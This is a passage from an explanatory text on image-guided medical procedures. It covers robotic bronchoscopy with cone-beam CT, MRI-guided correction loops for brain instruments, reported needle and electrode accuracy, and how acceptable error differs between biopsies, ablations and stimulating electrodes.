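The team used cone-beam CT, in which an X-ray arm rotates around the patient and a computer builds a 3D image. Each rotation took 5 to 8 seconds. After the first scan, the physicians adjusted the catheter and improved the needle's position in 46 nodules. A second adjustment improved it in another 17. Philips, which made the scanner, paid for part of the study.

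Casal and Casal take the first scan before inserting the needle. The physician identifies the catheter's tip and the nodule on the new image, and the robot moves the target on its map to match. They then insert the needle and scan again to confirm that it is in the nodule. If the nodule lies against the lung's lining or another vital structure, they stop the catheter at least 2 cm short for the first scan, because the catheter may already be closer to the real nodule than the map shows, or even past it.

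They also try to keep the lung closer to its planned shape. In a randomized trial they cite, a ventilation method that keeps some pressure in the lungs between breaths reduced the share of patients with lung collapse from 84% to 29%. For nodules near the diaphragm, which can move by up to 2.5 cm, they use smaller breaths. Roberto Casal is a paid consultant to Intuitive, though these precautions don't depend on the brand of robot.

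### Reaching the nodule and getting a diagnosis

Physicians nearly always get the tool into the nodule when they use scans during the procedure. *Improving Shape-Sensing Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy Outcomes with Mobile Cone-Beam Computed Tomography Guidance* (Bashour, Khan and colleagues, 2024) compared tool positions before and after scanning in the same 67 patients. The share with the tool in the nodule rose from 34.3% to 98.6%. The share was 99% in an Intuitive-sponsored study of 200 patients in London, according to the UK Health Research Authority's summary of *Tool Placement in Pulmonary Nodule using a Robotic Bronchoscopy System*. But only 85% of those patients received a clear diagnosis from the biopsy, since a needle in the right place can still collect too little tissue to identify a disease.

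The effect on diagnosis is harder to establish, partly because researchers count diagnoses differently. The strict definition, which two chest-medicine societies recommend, requires the sample itself to show a specific disease, whether cancer or a benign condition. Looser definitions also use later information, such as follow-up scans. *Bronchoscopy and the Pulmonologist in Contemporary Lung Cancer Care* (2026) reports that in one trial of 679 patients, the diagnostic yield (the share of procedures that led to a diagnosis) was 61.6% by the strict definition and 83.2% by the investigators' own.

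*The PRECIsE Study* (Ost, Folch and colleagues, 2026) measured the strict yield of robotic bronchoscopy without cone-beam CT. Husta and colleagues measured it when scans were used to update the robot's map. Kanchustambham describes a 2026 study that used the Monarch robot and compared patients with and without such scans.

| Study | Scan during the procedure | Strict yield | Main reason for caution |
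|---|---|---|---|
| Ost and colleagues, 305 procedures | No | 74.1% | First version of the robot, with new users |
| Husta and colleagues, 155 patients | Yes | 89.0% | No comparison group |
| Revelo and colleagues, 102 nodules | Yes | 70% | One hospital, in a region where a fungal infection of the lung is common |
| Monarch study, described by Kanchustambham | No | 70.9% | Drawn from past cases, so the two groups may have differed |
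| The same Monarch study | Yes | 71.7% | As above |

The 15-point gap between the first two studies is too large to be due to chance, and the nodules in Husta and colleagues' study were smaller, which should have made them harder to diagnose. But the physicians in that study may also have had more experience or a better version of the robot. The Monarch study found almost no benefit from the scanner, while the median radiation dose rose from 7.4 to 285.9 mGy. Physicians may have used the scanner for the more difficult nodules, which would have hidden a benefit.

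Bashour and colleagues avoided differences between patients by studying the same people twice, and found that the yield rose from 29.9% to 86.6%. But the lower figure is less than half the yield Ost and colleagues achieved without a scanner. The first attempt was probably less thorough than a complete biopsy by a team that could not use a scan afterwards, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

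Two randomized trials tested robotic bronchoscopy, but neither isolated the effect of the scan. In the Zurich trial, the robot with cone-beam CT produced a diagnosis in 84.6% of cases, compared with 23.1% for an ultrathin bronchoscope with two-dimensional X-ray images. The groups differed in both the bronchoscope and the imaging, and Kanchustambham treats the result as preliminary because it has been published only as a conference abstract. The other trial, *Robotic versus Electromagnetic Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions* (2025), obtained tissue from the nodule in 77.8% of patients with the robot and 75.5% with an older navigation system. The older system used X-ray images taken during the procedure to correct its target, whereas the scans in the robot group did not update the robot's map. This correction may have made up for the older system's less precise steering.

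The scans clearly reveal and reduce errors in position. They probably also lead to more diagnoses, but how many more will remain uncertain until a trial randomly assigns patients to the same robot with or without the scans.

### Checks before approving the first movement

A clinician who has no new scan can still test the registration by touching a known landmark with a tracked instrument. When the tip rests on the bridge of the nose, the display should show it there too. If the display shows it 3 mm away, the team should register again before anyone approves a path. It is better to touch several landmarks spread around the target, because a tilted plan can match at one point and be wrong elsewhere. Even then, the check can miss an error if all the landmarks are on skin or bone and the target has moved with the tissue underneath.

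The equivalent check in bronchoscopy is to drive the catheter to the part of the lung that contains the nodule and compare the camera's view with the map at each fork. Casal and Casal do this before accepting the registration. This comparison tests the match in the airways, but the nodule usually lies beyond the last fork the camera can see.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
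| Compare the name, side and date on the scan with the patient | The wrong scan, or an old one | Anything that has moved since |
| Follow the proposed path through the scan slice by slice | A vessel, bone or lung lining in the way | Registration error |
| Inspect each marker that the software has found | A marker in the wrong place on the scan | A marker that moved after the scan |
| Touch several landmarks, or compare several airway forks | A shifted or tilted plan | Movement of the target relative to the landmarks |
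| Watch the breathing trace during a breath-hold | A breath-hold at a different level from the scan | Lung collapse, or an organ that the needle pushes aside |
| Take a new scan showing instrument and target | The combined error from registration and moved tissue | Movement after the scan, or a target hidden by collapsed lung |

An ultrasound probe passed through the catheter is another way to check the nodule itself, without radiation. But collapsed lung or blood can look like a nodule on ultrasound. A cone-beam scan is the safer basis for approval when the ultrasound and the map agree but the lung around the target may have collapsed.

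The landmark check is quick, so the clinician can repeat it whenever someone bumps the table, the reference frame or the robot. But if the patient's position or the ventilator's settings have changed, the landmarks may still match even though the target has moved, and only a new image of the target will show the movement.

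## Correcting the aim in small steps

A new image is most useful while the team can still act on it, so some procedures follow a *correction loop*, a repeated cycle of measuring the error, proposing a movement, approving it and making it. ClearPoint, a system for guiding electrodes, biopsy needles and drug-delivery tubes into the brain, is a simple example because its aiming frame has no motors. Software calculates each movement, and the surgeon makes it by turning a knob.

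### From the first scan to the depth stop

The surgeon screws a plastic aiming frame to the patient's skull over the entry point. A tube called the targeting cannula runs through the frame and points into the head. It contains fluid that shows up on MRI scans, in a ball at the lower end and a column higher up, so software on a laptop can find the tube on a scan and calculate where it is pointing. The frame's instructions for use, ClearPoint Neuro's *SMARTFrame XG Trajectory Frame* (2026), describe four coloured knobs:

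| Knob | Movement | Range | Entry point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Pitch, a tilt about the pivot | 33° either way | Stays the same |
| Orange | Roll, a tilt in the other direction | 26° either way | Stays the same |
| Yellow | X, a sideways shift of the whole tube | 2.5 mm either way | Moves |
| Green | Y, a shift at right angles to X | 2.5 mm either way | Moves |

When the patient's head is out of reach inside the scanner, the surgeon turns the knobs with an extension about 60 cm long. The head has to stay still throughout.

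ClearPoint Neuro's *ClearPoint 3.0 User's Guide* (2026) describes the loop. The team scans the whole head with the frame in place, and the software finds the markers in the frame's base. The surgeon confirms that it has found them correctly, then reviews the planned path again in case the brain has shifted. The software then extends the line of the tube to the depth of the target. The distance by which this line misses the target is the predicted radial error, and the screen shows how far to turn the blue and orange knobs to remove it.

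After the surgeon adjusts the aim, the team takes a single image slice through the top of the tube. The software calculates where the slice should be, but staff have to type the position into the scanner's console by hand. If someone enters a position of −32.5 towards the patient's left on a Siemens scanner, the console changes it to 32.5 towards the right and treats the next entry as a distance to the right. Anyone who then copies the next "left" value unchanged will scan the wrong place. To catch such errors, the software checks that each new image cuts through the tube, matches the requested settings and is up to date.

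The software then draws an outline where it has detected the tube. Every later instruction depends on this position, so the surgeon compares the outline with the tube's bright signal on the image and can drag the outline into place if it is wrong. The team repeats the cycle of turning and scanning, and ClearPoint Neuro suggests continuing until the predicted error is below 1.0 mm.

For the fine adjustment, the team takes two sets of images along the tube, at right angles to each other. The software finds the tube in each set and averages the two predicted paths. If the paths differ, the tube may have moved between the scans, or the scanner may have distorted an image. A warning then shows how far apart the paths are at the top and bottom of the tube, and how far apart they would be at the target.

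The surgeon can make the last correction by tilting the tube again or by shifting it sideways with the yellow and green knobs. A sideways shift also moves the entry point, which the predicted error doesn't measure. Suppose the tube enters at the planned point but is aimed 2 mm too far left. Shifting it 2 mm to the right brings the path through the target and reduces the predicted error to zero, but the instrument will now enter the brain 2 mm to the right of the plan. Halfway down, it will still be 1 mm off the path that the surgeon approved. The surgeon can detect a blood vessel there only by scrolling through the images along the new path.

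The last setting is the depth. The software gives the distance from the top of the frame to the target, and the surgeon marks it on the instrument and fixes a stop there. If the predicted error is still above 1.5 mm, the software displays a warning, but the surgeon decides whether to go ahead. The surgeon then pushes the instrument in by hand, to feel the tissue, and can stop partway for a scan.

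The procedure has changed little over the years. In *Magnetic Resonance Imaging‐Guided Delivery of Neural Stem Cells into the Basal Ganglia*, Malloy, Li and colleagues (2016) followed the same sequence in three baboon cadaver heads. They turned the blue and orange knobs first, used the yellow and green knobs for the final adjustment, and then set the depth stop. They too repeated the scans until the error was under 1 mm.

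This is the same "advice only" arrangement that helps nurses scan the heart, and it is fairly safe for a similar reason: the surgeon adjusts the aim before the instrument enters the brain.

### What the early tests found

In 2011, researchers reported the first tests of ClearPoint, on models and cadaver heads. They first checked the software's predictions in 18 experiments with a water-filled model. The predictions were wrong by an average of 0.9 mm (standard deviation 0.5 mm) for pitch and roll, and by 0.7 mm (0.3 mm) for sideways shifts. The sideways errors tended slightly towards the front and the outer side of the head, so they were not purely random.

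In 16 experiments with a gelatin-filled skull, the average radial error was 0.5 mm (0.3 mm). The team also compared ClearPoint with Nexframe, an older aiming device, in six procedures on three cadaver heads. The radial error was 0.2 mm with ClearPoint and 0.6 mm with Nexframe, and both took about an hour and a half.

The final errors were smaller than the errors in the software's predictions. A loop makes this possible because each new image shows where the tube ended up, and the next correction starts from there. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers used different models for the two measurements.

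Later tests also gave errors of about a millimetre or less. When the maker applied for FDA clearance of a new software version, it reported nine test placements, all accurate to 1.0 mm or better, according to the copy of the application summary published by Innolitics (2018). The monkey experiment described earlier, *A Preliminary Study on the Accuracy of MRI-Guided Thalamic Infusion of AAV2-GFP*, compared the predicted radial error with the actual one for three insertions:

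| Insertion | Predicted radial error | Actual radial error | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First animal, right side | 0.7 mm | 0.6 mm | 0.1 mm too shallow |
| Second animal, right side | 0.3 mm | 0.2 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Second animal, left side | 0.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.2 mm too shallow |

The predictions were accurate to within 0.2 mm, but there were only three insertions, and several of the researchers worked for ClearPoint Neuro. The repeated scans correct only the direction of the tube. The surgeon sets the depth once, with a ruler, which is probably why the depth error in the second insertion was three times the radial error.

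### How quickly the error shrinks

If the tube's angle is wrong by θ and the target lies at a distance L from the pivot, the tip will miss by

L tan θ.

An error of 2° therefore puts the tip 2.8 mm off target at 80 mm and 4.4 mm off at 125 mm. ClearPoint Neuro warns against aiming deeper than 125 mm because it has not validated the system's accuracy beyond that distance. Errors in pitch and roll act at right angles. If the pitch is off by 2° and the roll by 1.65° at 80 mm, the tip misses by 2.8 mm in one direction and 2.3 mm in the other, or √(2.8² + 2.3²) = 3.6 mm in total.

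One correction rarely removes the whole error, because the knobs, the image and the software's calculation are all slightly imprecise. If each correction removes a fraction g of the error, the error left after n corrections is

eₙ = e₀(1 − g)ⁿ.

With g = 0.8, an error of 3.6 mm becomes 0.72 mm after one correction and 0.14 mm after two. It takes one correction to get below 1.0 mm and two to get below 0.5 mm.

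Each measurement is slightly wrong, and the next correction includes that mistake, so the error does not keep shrinking with every correction as the formula predicts. The geometry can also magnify the measurement error. If the software finds the top of the tube 1 mm too far to the left, and the target is twice as far below the pivot as the top of the tube is above it, the predicted position at the target will be 2 mm too far to the right.

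Suppose these measurement errors are random, with a standard deviation of s in one direction. Each correction removes a fraction g of the measured error, which is the true error plus the measurement error. After many cycles, the true error no longer shrinks but varies around zero with a standard deviation of

s√(g / (2 − g)).

If s is 0.3 mm and g is 0.8, this is about 0.24 mm. The team may sometimes reach 0.14 mm, but not reliably. Once the measured error is no larger than the measurement noise, another turn of the knob is about as likely to worsen the aim as to improve it. A surgeon who insists on a smaller error will use up time without gaining accuracy.

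Smaller corrections average out some of the noise. With g = 0.4, the standard deviation falls to 0.15 mm, but bringing a 5 mm error below 0.5 mm takes five corrections at 40% each instead of two at 80%.

### When corrections make the error worse

A correction can also be too large. Suppose the target is 80 mm from the pivot but the software calculates as if it were 40 mm away. The resulting tilt will move the tip twice as far as it should, so an error of 3.6 mm to the left will become 3.6 mm to the right. The next correction will move the tip back to 3.6 mm left. The table shows the error along one axis only, and a minus sign means that the tip is on the other side of the target.

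| What each correction does | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 80% of the error | 3.6 mm | 0.72 mm | 0.14 mm | 0.03 mm |
| Moves the tip 1.5 times as far as needed | 3.6 mm | −1.8 mm | 0.9 mm | −0.45 mm |
| Moves it twice as far as needed | 3.6 mm | −3.6 mm | 3.6 mm | −3.6 mm |
| Moves it 2.2 times as far as needed | 3.6 mm | −4.3 mm | 5.2 mm | −6.2 mm |
| Removes 80%, but the target then moves 1 mm further away | 3.6 mm | 1.72 mm | 1.34 mm | 1.27 mm |

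A modest overcorrection brings the tip closer each time, but if each movement is at least twice as large as it should be, the error never shrinks. The surgeon can recognize this because ClearPoint displays the error's direction and size. If the error switches sides after each correction without getting smaller, approving another suggestion won't help, and the team should look for the cause. Turning a knob the right amount in the wrong direction is also easy to spot, because the error doubles from 3.6 mm to 7.2 mm.

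In the last row, the target keeps moving away, and the error settles at 1.25 mm however often the surgeon corrects it, so it never falls below a 1.0 mm threshold. This pattern suggests that something is moving, such as the head in its holder or the frame on the skull.

The team can see all these problems only if the new image shows the movement, and the quick slice through the top of the tube doesn't show the target. If the brain shifts after the last full scan, the software keeps comparing the tube with the target's old position. The loop can't remove the resulting error, just as it can't remove a registration error. The team needs a new scan of the brain and, if the target has moved, a new plan.

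ClearPoint also has a correction for errors that the loop missed, but it can do harm if the surgeon misjudges the cause. When an instrument lands in the wrong place, the surgeon can scan the tube again and check whether its aim has changed since before insertion. According to ClearPoint Neuro, a change means that the tube, the patient or the scanner table has moved. If the aim is the same, either the instrument bent during insertion or the scanner distorted the images.

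If distortion caused the error, it should recur, so the surgeon can compensate by aiming for a point on the opposite side of the target. For example, if the instrument landed 1.5 mm too far left, aiming 1.5 mm to the right of the target should correct the error. But if someone knocked the frame, the error won't recur, and this adjustment will create a new error of 1.5 mm to the right. ClearPoint Neuro therefore tells surgeons to rule out every other cause first.

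### A robot that repeats the cycle itself

*Hybrid pneumatic-hydraulic actuation for MRI-guided robotic stereotactic neurointervention* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that aims its needle guide without a surgeon turning knobs. The robot works inside an MRI scanner and uses air to drive its joints for large movements and fluid for small ones. People choose the target and the path. The robot moves the guide towards the path, a scan shows where the guide is, and the software calculates the next movement.

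The air-driven joints correct the aim until the position is within 2 mm and the angle within 1°. The fluid-driven joints then continue until the errors are below 0.5 mm and 0.3°. Each step multiplies the calculated correction by K and adds the result to the old joint position. The team included K to prevent overshooting. It has much the same role as g in the formulas above, with the same trade-off between stability and speed.

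The robot needed four to seven cycles, and positioning took about 30 minutes. In the cadaver tests, each alignment scan lasted 87 seconds, so scanning would have taken only 6 to 10 minutes of that time. The team hopes to cut the cycles to one or two and the total time to 10 minutes.

Drilling the hole in the skull can let the brain shift, so the team took another full scan afterwards. The brain had moved noticeably in the cadavers, so the team updated the target and the path, and the robot realigned itself. Repeated scans of the guide alone could not have corrected for this movement.

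A second loop guided the needle's insertion. Someone pushed the needle the first 5 to 10 mm by hand, and a soft, air-powered gripper then advanced it at about 0.13 mm per second. At first the scanner produced an image every 2.5 seconds, during which the needle moved about 0.3 mm. For roughly the last 10 mm, the team used sharper images that took 17.9 seconds each. At the same speed, the needle would have travelled 2.3 mm during each image, so the gripper advanced it in short steps and paused for each one.

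The mean tip error was 0.39 mm in seven gelatin models, 0.68 mm in four cadaver experiments and 0.14 mm in the one live pig. These are excellent results, but a single pig provides little evidence of how often the robot would miss in living tissue.

The main decision that has passed from person to machine is when the aim is good enough. With ClearPoint, the surgeon looks at the predicted error and decides whether to correct the aim again or start the insertion. The Shanghai robot starts the insertion automatically when the predicted radial error is below 0.5 mm. The surgeon also no longer approves each movement. People still choose the path and the threshold beforehand.

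A tired or hurried team can't relax a fixed threshold, but such a threshold limits only the size of the error, not its direction. A surgeon might reject an error of 0.4 mm that brings the needle closer to a vessel and accept one of 1.2 mm that takes it further away. A robot with a threshold between those two values would go ahead in the first case and keep correcting in the second.

A loop that stops at the first reading below its threshold also tends to stop on readings that are too low. If the true error is 0.6 mm and the scan shows 0.45 mm, the robot will go ahead. This may partly explain why the average error in the cadavers was above 0.5 mm, although tip error also includes depth error and needle bending, which the predicted radial error leaves out. A second scan before insertion would catch some of these falsely low readings.

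Huang and colleagues expect that letting surgeons overrule the robot, and check the alignment on an MRI scan before the needle advances, may suit hospitals better than removing the surgeon. They also propose a force-sensing needle, so that the robot can stop at once if the needle meets abnormal resistance. In their experiments, starting the insertion manually already gave the team a natural point to stop.

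### How small steps help the person in charge

When a surgeon approves a complete plan and sees the result only at the end, any mistake in the system's calculations shows up too late. The Vienna team, for instance, measured its tip errors on a scan taken when the electrodes were already in the brain. In a correction loop, the surgeon tests the calculations before the insertion. Each suggested correction comes with a predicted result, which the surgeon can check on the next image. If the error was predicted to drop to almost nothing but doubles instead, the surgeon knows that something is wrong without needing to understand the software.

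Stopping is also easy at this stage. The surgeon can leave the knobs alone, take another scan or abandon the path, and the patient loses only some time. With a motor-driven robot, stopping is as easy only if the robot waits for approval between movements or someone can halt it before the next one.

Keeping each movement small also helps, but the equipment doesn't necessarily ensure this. ClearPoint's frame limits sideways shifts to 2.5 mm but allows 33° of pitch, which would move the aim by 52 mm at a depth of 80 mm. The steps are small because the software prescribes small ones and the surgeon follows the instructions. Anyone judging a motor-driven system should therefore ask whether it has a maximum movement per approval and what enforces that limit.

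Small steps can also add up. Five approved 1 mm movements in the same direction take the instrument 5 mm from where it started, although none of them looked alarming. A display that shows only the latest correction hides this total. The surgeon also needs to see how far the current path has departed from the approved one along its whole length, because a path that has shifted sideways can still reach the target but cross a vessel on the way.

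### Where the protection runs out

Repetition can turn approval into a habit. Seven cycles with two knobs each produce 14 very similar instructions, and a surgeon who has seen 12 good ones has less reason to examine the thirteenth, even though it may be based on a wrongly detected tube. Experiments are needed to measure how often people approve wrong advice, but designers can at least leave out approvals that nobody has a reason to refuse. An approval step is more useful after an unexpected result, such as an increased error or two inconsistent scans, than after every routine turn.

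Each MRI scan takes time, usually while the patient is under anaesthetic. ClearPoint can also work with CT, but each check then requires a whole-head scan, which adds to the radiation dose. To limit the number of scans, the CT version can display all four knob adjustments at once, so the surgeon can correct both the entry point and the target in one cycle. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means larger changes between checks.

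Because each scan adds to the procedure, teams are also tempted to skip the last one. ClearPoint Neuro allows this in one situation: when the surgeon has aimed off to compensate for image distortion, the instrument may be inserted without another scan of the tube, because a new scan might be distorted differently. The company warns that any mistake in turning the knobs will then go unnoticed until the instrument is in the brain. Without that scan, the procedure is no longer a loop of moving and measuring, and the surgeon relies on a single movement being right.

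Most importantly, not every step can be reversed the way a knob can be turned back. If the needle pierces a vessel, withdrawing it doesn't repair the hole. ClearPoint Neuro advises surgeons to consider scanning several times during insertion, partly to detect bleeding early. These scans can limit the harm from a pierced vessel, but they can't prevent the puncture. To do that, surgeons have to inspect the whole path beforehand and stop when the resistance feels wrong.

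Even without bleeding, the first insertion makes later corrections harder. The surgeon must take the instrument out completely before adjusting the frame, so each further attempt means another pass through the brain. The instrument may also slip back into its earlier track. ClearPoint Neuro considers this very likely if the error is less than half the instrument's thickness, and advises against reinsertion in that case. With a needle 1.6 mm thick, like the one in the Shanghai experiments, a surgeon could see an error of 0.7 mm on the scan and still have no good way to correct it.

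## Judging whether the final position is good enough

Once an instrument is in the body, the clinician can leave it in place, adjust it, or take it out and try again. The *acceptance threshold* is the largest error at which the clinician goes ahead or leaves the instrument in place. ClearPoint Neuro suggests a limit for the predicted error during aiming, but tells users to judge for themselves whether the system is accurate enough for their needs. To judge this, they need to know how far instruments usually land from the target and how much a miss of that size matters to the patient.

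### How far needles land from their targets

Few trials have randomly assigned patients to a robot or a physician working by hand. *Comparison of robotic versus manual needle insertion for CT-guided intervention* (Hiraki, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) did so with 22 patients who needed a biopsy. In the robot group, the physician sat behind a lead shield and moved the needle by remote control while watching CT images in near real time. The mean tip error was 4.8 mm with the robot and 7.0 mm by hand.

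The p-value published beside these figures, below 0.001, comes from a test of whether the robot was less than 3 mm worse than working by hand, not whether it was better. The measured difference was 2.1 mm in the robot's favour, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data) ran from 4.7 mm better to 0.4 mm worse. The trial therefore did not show that the robot was more accurate. The two groups also had different physicians, and more of the robot's targets were in places that breathing doesn't move, such as the thigh.

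The robot kept radiation away from the physicians, although those in the manual group received a median dose of only 1 microsievert. Physicians using the robot ran the scanner for 21.4 seconds, compared with 8.8 in the manual group, but neither the patients' dose nor the insertion time differed significantly. Both groups had only minor complications.

Much of the error probably came from tissue movement and judgement by eye rather than from the robot's mechanics. The target was a point on a saved picture of the plan, and it shifted with the tissue as the needle went in, so the physicians had to estimate where it had gone. Earlier tests of the same robot support this explanation. Komaki, Hiraki and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic CT-guided out-of-plane needle insertion*, found that its angles in a sponge were accurate enough to bring the tip within about 1 mm of the target at a depth of 8 cm.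 In live pigs, where the target was a 1 mm metal ball, the mean tip error was 5.0 mm when the operator inserted the needle in one go and 2.5 mm when the operator stopped halfway, and again 1 cm before the target, to scan and correct the angle.

These corrections lengthened the average insertion from 14 seconds to 12 minutes and increased the radiation dose more than fivefold. The operator made the corrected insertions after the uncorrected ones, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

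Results in pigs can be too optimistic. *Robotic assistance for percutaneous needle insertion in the kidney* (De Baere, Roux and colleagues, 2022) tested a guide-holding robot called Epione. One experienced radiologist inserted eight needles into pig kidneys with a mean tip error of 2.8 mm and corrected none of them. *Robotic-assisted needle placement in CT-guided percutaneous ablation in the abdomen* (Bonnet, Tselikas and colleagues, 2026) followed six radiologists who used Epione in 54 patients with abdominal tumours. The mean tip error after the first insertion was 11.1 mm.

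The radiologists adjusted 105 of the 108 needles by hand. Half of the needles needed only a change of depth, 45 needed a change of direction, and six had to come out completely. The mean error fell to 2.5 mm, and the paper's abstract gives only this corrected figure. Anyone comparing robots therefore needs to know whether a published error was measured before or after people corrected the needle. *Feasibility, safety and accuracy of a novel robotic navigation system* gives both figures. In 11 liver treatments, the median error fell from 6.2 mm to 2.2 mm after a median of two repositionings and three scans.

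Robots may still reduce the number of corrections. In *Robotic versus freehand CT-guided radiofrequency ablation of pulmonary metastases*, the median number of corrections was zero with a robot and 4.5 without one. Complications, most of them mild, followed 6 of 20 robotic sessions and 15 of 20 freehand ones, but the study was not randomized. Bonnet and colleagues object to counting corrections this way because a radiologist working freehand always advances the needle in steps between scans, as part of the method rather than to repair a failed insertion.

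Preparation can also use up any time that a robot saves during insertion. *Robot-assisted lumbar facet joint infiltration improves accuracy and reduces radiation exposure* compared 220 robotic and 220 manual needle placements in artificial spines. The robot put 82% of needles in the intended area, against 69% by hand. However, the robotic procedure took 27.4 minutes, including about 21 for set-up and planning, while the manual procedure took 11.6.

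### How far electrodes land from theirs

Brain electrodes usually end up closer to their targets, probably in part because the skull holds the guide steady. Martin, Larson and colleagues worked inside an MRI scanner and took images when the probe was one third, two thirds and all the way in (*Accuracy and Outcome Assessment for MR Guided Deep Brain Stimulator Implantation*, 2007). Ziechmann, Mann and colleagues used a robot and scanned each patient before the operation ended (*Accurate Repositioning of Deep Brain Stimulation Electrodes May Preserve Clinical Efficacy*, 2025). Mostofi, Scott and colleagues used a stereotactic frame (*Factors affecting targeting accuracy in minimally invasive twist drill deep brain stimulation*, 2025). *How I do it* describes robotic placement of recording electrodes for epilepsy.

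| Series | Guidance | Number | Mean error | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | MRI | 41 electrodes | 1.2 mm radial | Aim changed before insertion in 39%; a second pass for 4 electrodes |
| Ziechmann and colleagues | Robot | 172 patients | 0.92 mm radial, in the 20 patients with complete data | Electrodes repositioned in 38 patients (22%) |
| Mostofi and colleagues | Frame | 171 electrodes | 1.4 mm from target to electrode | None moved later for a poor effect |
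| *How I do it* | Robot | 952 electrodes | 1.7 mm registration error; no tip error given | None |

When Martin and colleagues changed the aim before insertion, the electrodes ended up as close to the target as those whose first aim was good. Second passes through the brain were less accurate, with a mean error of 1.8 mm. Ziechmann and colleagues did better on their second passes, with an error of 0.86 mm in the six patients they analysed. They had noticed that an electrode usually misses in the same direction twice, as it did in 72% of their revisions, so they aimed the second pass to the side of the target opposite the first miss. *Surgical Technique for Repositioning Deep Brain Stimulation Electrodes* (2025) describes the method, which resembles ClearPoint's correction for distorted images. Both fail if the cause of the first miss doesn't recur.

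Comparisons of the accuracy of robots and frames give mixed results. *Efficacy and safety of robot-assisted vs. stereotactic framework deep brain stimulation* reports a mean error of 1.43 mm with a robot and 1.91 mm with a frame. For epilepsy electrodes, the pooled analysis *Robot-assisted versus frame-based stereoelectroencephalography (sEEG) electrode implantation in drug-resistant epilepsy* found a difference in radial error of only 0.07 mm. But it pooled just two small studies, and their results are consistent with a true difference of about 0.7 mm or more in either direction.

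### Whether greater accuracy helps patients

In the Okayama biopsy trial, the needle reached the lesion and the laboratory got a usable sample in all 22 patients. The lesions averaged more than 24 mm across in both groups, so a difference of 2 mm was unlikely to matter.

Bonnet and colleagues covered 60 of 61 tumours, with a mean minimum margin of 5.6 mm. Yet the cancer had come back at the treated spot in a quarter of the patients followed for a year. They point to the size of the tumours, patients lost to follow-up and margins deliberately kept small to protect nearby organs. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the robot raised or lowered the recurrence rate.

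There is more evidence on brain stimulation, but it is mixed. In *Robotic arm vs. stereotactic frame in deep brain stimulation surgery*, patients did about equally well with the robot and the frame, although the robot was slightly more precise. *Efficacy and safety of robot-assisted vs. stereotactic framework deep brain stimulation* reports greater improvement with the robot. After a year, a standard score of movement symptoms had dropped by 16.8 points in the robot group and 13.6 in the frame group. That study was retrospective, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and a half-millimetre difference in accuracy seems too small to explain the gap. Ziechmann and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 40 studies and 1,391 patients in which errors of up to 1.86 mm did not reduce the benefit.

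That analysis mostly compared the average errors of whole studies, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a single badly placed electrode. Mostofi and colleagues add that teams with poor accuracy may not publish it. In an older series that Ziechmann and colleagues describe, 19 patients had responded poorly to stimulation because their electrodes were badly placed, and 17 improved after surgeons moved the electrodes. So correcting a large error helps patients, but there is no good evidence that reducing an error from 1.5 mm to 1 mm does.

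One reason may be that the plan itself is imperfect, so a surgeon can hit the planned point exactly and still leave the electrode in a mediocre place. *How accurately are subthalamic nucleus electrodes implanted* measured the distance from 226 electrodes to the ideal stimulation site in each patient, not to the planned target. The median was 1.62 mm, and 12.4% of the electrodes were more than 3 mm away.

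### Why a biopsy, an ablation and an electrode need different thresholds

A biopsy needle has to reach tissue inside the lesion. If the clinician aims at the centre of a round lesion of diameter D, the tip lands inside as long as the tip error is below

D/2.

Komaki and colleagues thought their worst uncorrected insertion, which missed by 8.3 mm, might be acceptable for a biopsy of a lesion at least 17 mm wide. By the same reasoning, a 10 mm lesion allows a miss of less than 5 mm, and a careful clinician would want an error well below that because the lesion's edge is hard to locate exactly. In *Initial Clinical Experience With ClearPoint SmartFrame Array–Aided Stereotactic Procedures*, Sterk, Taha and colleagues (2022) reported nine brain biopsies of lesions averaging 9.9 mm. The radial error was below 2 mm, and every biopsy gave a diagnosis.

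Ablation destroys a tumour with heat or cold around the needle, and it should also destroy a margin of healthy tissue. If the tumour has radius r, the treated zone has radius R, and the centre of the zone is off by e, the thinnest margin is

m = R − r − e.

If a tumour is 25 mm wide and the treated zone is 40 mm wide, a perfectly placed needle leaves a margin of 7.5 mm all round. A team that wants a margin of at least 5 mm can then accept a placement error of up to 2.5 mm. An error of 11 mm, about the average before adjustment in Bonnet and colleagues' patients, would leave part of the tumour untreated. With a zone only 36 mm wide, the acceptable error shrinks to 0.5 mm.

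The clinician can also fix a thin margin by adding a needle instead of moving one. In one kidney treatment that Bonnet and colleagues illustrate, three needles froze too little tissue on one side, so the radiologist added a fourth. The margin is therefore a better test than the tip error. This may explain why the less experienced radiologists in the same study finished with smaller errors than their seniors, 1.8 mm against 2.7 mm. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that the seniors were more willing to accept a needle slightly off centre if the treatment would still cover the tumour.

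A stimulating electrode has a much smaller target. The subthalamic nucleus, which surgeons often stimulate in Parkinson's disease, measures about 3 × 5 × 12 mm according to *Anatomical targeting for electrode localization in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*. A 2 mm shift from the centre puts the electrode outside the nucleus if it is along the shortest side, but well inside if it is along the longest.

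Depth error matters less than radial error, because the electrode has several contacts along its length and clinicians can choose which to switch on. Mostofi and colleagues found four electrodes that passed within 2 mm of the target but had tips more than 4 mm from the planned position. The surgeons had pushed them too far along an accurate path. All four would have failed a 2 mm limit on tip error but met the same limit on radial error.

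Ziechmann and colleagues generally reposition an electrode if the radial error exceeds 1.5 mm. They also reposition it for smaller errors if they expect side effects, for example when at least half of the electrode seems to lie in the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibres beside the target. Larger errors can be acceptable for electrodes that only record. In *Frameless Stereotaxy in Stereoelectroencephalography Using Intraoperative Computed Tomography*, the team left two poorly placed epilepsy electrodes in position because the electrodes could still pick up useful signals.

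A single limit of 5 mm would suit many biopsies but would allow a stimulating electrode to sit outside its nucleus. A limit of 1.5 mm would force radiologists to repeat biopsies that had already reached the lesion. Teams can agree beforehand on an error limit and a maximum number of attempts for each procedure. In their pig experiment, for example, De Baere and colleagues accepted a tip within 5 mm of the target and allowed only one more attempt if it was further away.

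### Whether to move an electrode that is 2 mm off

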